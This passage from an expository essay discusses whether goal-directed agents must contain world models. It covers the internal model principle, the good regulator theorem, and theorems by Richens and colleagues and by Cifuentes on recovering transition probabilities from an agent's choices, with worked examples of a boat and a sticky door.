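A second result, the *internal model principle*, comes from control theory. B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham formulated it in 1976. Suppose a motor has to keep a boat at a marked spot in a river. Let $x$ be the boat's distance downstream of the mark in metres, $d$ the speed of the current, and $u$ the speed that the motor adds, with negative numbers for upstream. Then

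$$\dot x = d + u.$$

A simple rule is to push harder the further the boat has drifted, say $u = -0.5x$. If the current flows at 1 metre per second, the boat comes to rest where $0.5x = 1$, which is 2 metres downstream of the mark. This rule can't hold the boat at the mark, because the motor would switch off there. The governor has the same limitation.

To remove the error completely, engineers add an *integrator*, a stored quantity $z$ that keeps a running total of the deviation:

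$$\dot z = x, \qquad u = -0.5x - 0.1z.$$

The total keeps growing as long as the boat is downstream of the mark. The boat can come to rest only when $x = 0$, and the motor must then cancel the current, so $0.1z = 1$ and $z = 10$.

According to the principle, a controller that must remove a disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system changes slightly, must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. A steady current satisfies $\dot d = 0$, and the integrator satisfies $\dot z = 0$ when the boat is on its mark. If the current rose and fell with the tide, the integrator alone would leave the boat swaying around the mark. The controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency as the tide.

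The stored total, $z$, does surprisingly well on the five questions. Once the boat has settled, $z$ carries information about the current's speed, and the motor uses that information. $z$ is decoupled, because no sensor measures the current and the position reading is zero. If the current suddenly stopped, the motor would at first drive the boat upstream at 1 metre per second, as if the current were still flowing. This is misrepresentation if the function of $z$ is to indicate the current, but someone could also say that $z$ correctly records the total of past deviations.

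Even on the generous reading, the integrator represents only one number about the river. It doesn't encode what the boat would do if the motor did something else. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem both define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that don't use one. He concludes that neither is evidence that an agent needs an internal model to have an optimal policy.

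*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a broader theorem by changing what it means to have a model. Under its definition, a system has a model if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to what it senses. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, although the model may be trivial. But because the observer imposes the model from outside, the theorem doesn't show whether anything inside the controller functions as a model. This limitation would matter to a realist, though perhaps not to an instrumentalist.

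### Agents that can pursue many goals

The heater and the boat each have a single task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) derive a much stronger conclusion in *General agents contain world models* by considering agents that can pursue many different goals. They present this conclusion as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can sense what it needs instead of storing it.

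Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed *transition probability* $P_{ss'}(a)$. They count any sufficiently accurate estimate of these probabilities as a world model, because anyone who knew all the probabilities could simulate the environment.

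A basic goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of goals in a sequence is its *depth*. A composite goal gives a choice of sequences, and completing any one of them is enough.

The agent receives a goal and selects its actions without randomness. It doesn't have to be perfect, but there must be a limit $\delta$ on its *regret*, how far its success rate falls short of the best possible rate. For every goal up to depth $n$,

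$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\max}(\text{success}).$$

If $\delta = 0.2$ and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose a robot often has to go through a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut again afterwards. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot goals with two options:

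- press the left button, then push the door on ten separate visits, with *at most* $k$ openings; or
- press the right button, then push the door on ten separate visits, with *more than* $k$ openings.

The robot's first action reveals which option it is pursuing. The number of openings $X$ follows a binomial distribution, so the best possible success rate for the first option is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{10}{r}\,0.7^r\,0.3^{10-r}.$$

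This is 35% for $k = 6$ and 62% for $k = 7$. An optimal robot therefore presses the right button when $k$ is 6 and the left button when $k$ is 7. The experimenter tries each value of $k$ in turn, finds the first one, $k^*$, for which the robot presses the left button, and estimates the probability as

$$\hat P = \frac{k^* - \tfrac12}{10} = 0.65.$$

With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives all the transition probabilities.

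If the robot isn't optimal, it may switch a little too early or too late. But it can't switch far from the right place without choosing an option that is much less likely to succeed, which would break the limit on its regret. Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The button press adds one more, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. The table shows the largest possible error for the sticky door.

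| Pushes | Depth $n$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.046 |

In the last column, an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode the probability to within 0.046 if the guarantee covers goals with 1,000 pushes. The result is weaker for rare events. If the door fell off its hinges once in 10,000 pushes, a robot that treated this as impossible could still meet the success-rate guarantee for goals with 100 pushes.

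Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the experimenter can use simpler goals, which offer a choice between just two sequences. For example, the experimenter could ask the robot to make the door either open several times in a row or fail to open once. An optimal robot chooses three openings in a row (a 34% chance) over one failure (30%), but one failure over four openings in a row (24%). If $p$ is the probability that the door opens on a given try, the first choice implies that $p^3 \ge 1 - p$ and the second that $p^4 \le 1 - p$, so $p$ must be between 0.68 and 0.73.

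### Agents that look only one step ahead

None of this applies to an agent that is only good at reaching goals in one step. To open a door in one step, a robot only needs to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of a transition probability from the choices of such a *myopic* agent. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's choices. The result means that a myopic agent doesn't need a world model to succeed, though it may still have one.

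Many agents are between these extremes, because they plan for the long term but always for the same reward. We can calculate how much their choices tell an observer who knows the reward but starts out treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ rules that assign one action to each state. In almost every environment, exactly one of these rules is optimal. Each rule is also optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels of two actions turns one possible environment into another that is equally likely. Learning which rule is optimal therefore provides

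$$\log_2 |A|^{|S|} = |S|\log_2|A| \text{ bits}.$$

This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its discounted total or its long-run average.

An observer who sees which of five actions a policy takes in each of 20 states gains about 46 bits of information. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and 46 bits can't determine even one of them exactly. So excellent performance at one task implies that the policy reflects something about the environment, but much less than a world model. An agent that can pursue many goals reveals more, because its behaviour for each new goal depends on a different consequence of the same probabilities.

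### An agent that sees nothing

The original theorem applies only to agents that see the whole state and don't choose at random. Cifuentes removes both restrictions. A randomising agent needs a regret limit below one half, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two buttons and reveal nothing. Oddly, even an agent that receives the same observation in every state must still encode the transition probabilities to meet the condition.

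Cifuentes explains this by looking at what the goals demand. Suppose the robot is blind and doesn't know when it is at the door. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually push the door ten times, and the goal has no time limit. The robot needs skill only for its first action, pressing the button for the option that is more likely to come true, and it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so.

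These goals therefore test whether an agent can bet correctly on how often something will happen more than whether it can navigate. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem for partly hidden environments false. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the blind robot could do equally well in any environment, and nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

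### Whether the agent has the model or the procedure builds it

Suppose engineers built the door robot as a huge table with a row for every combination of goal and history, each listing one action. The row for $k = 6$ contains "right button" and the row for $k = 7$ contains "left button". The number 0.7 isn't in the table. An experimenter can derive it only by comparing many rows and applying the binomial formula. We might suspect that the extraction procedure builds the model, much as a powerful enough probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network.

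Richens and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. Their procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and its only input is the agent's policy. Unlike a probe, it doesn't learn from labelled examples. They argue that, because of those labels, a model found by a probe could be in the agent, the probe or both. Their procedure gets information about the door only from the robot's choices, so the policy must contain that information.

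Their experiments support this reply. They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the procedure faithfully recovered these agents' own inaccurate estimates. If the procedure produced the probabilities by itself, its accuracy wouldn't depend so much on what the agent had learned.

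The agents also failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, all of these agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used the estimates to choose their actions. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can recover a model that designers built in, but they don't show that an agent without a built-in model develops one.

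The reply also leaves open how the agent stores and uses the information. Suppose a mouse always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. If we assume that it always finds the cheese, we can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes, but the mouse may only have a habit of chewing yellow things. In the same way, the experimenter assumes that the robot is competent and works out the probability from its choices.

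Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

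A truly general agent is plausibly not a table, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no network could store a separate answer for each. A network that handles them all probably computes its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But the proof uses only about one goal per push for each transition. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so a table for 100 pushes would need only about 200,000 rows for the first actions, which a modern network could memorise.

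An intervention could distinguish the two cases. Suppose experimenters find a state that seems to encode how often the door opens, and they change it from 0.7 to 0.4. If the robot computes its choices from this state, it should switch buttons at around 4 openings out of 10 instead of 7. It should also become more willing to take a detour around the door when it has to be somewhere quickly. If its choices are stored in a table instead, changing one row would leave the others unchanged.

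Richens and colleagues argue that using such an edit to show that an agent has a world model risks circularity, because expecting the agent to adapt its behaviour consistently afterwards amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model of the world. This would be a problem if experimenters took the adaptation for granted, but they observe whether it happens. The Sokoban agent, for example, could have carried on as before when researchers edited its plans.

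### Models in agents that fail the test

The theorem also doesn't work in reverse. An agent can have a good world model and still fail the regret condition, for example because it makes planning mistakes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may then miss what the agent has learned, but that probing its internal states could still find it. Suppose the sticky-door robot stores the correct probability but always presses the left button because of a fault in its last layer. The procedure would indicate that the door never opens, although a probe could read 0.7 from an earlier layer.

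Most of the controllers that researchers have examined don't meet the theorem's conditions. The Sokoban agent doesn't take goals as an input, so researchers can't offer it a choice between two goals, and they found its partial model of the game only by examining its internal states. Robot policies do accept instructions, but a policy that reaches for the ketchup when asked for the milk has no regret guarantee even over these two goals. Neither its failure with the milk nor its success with the ketchup shows whether it has a model of the table.
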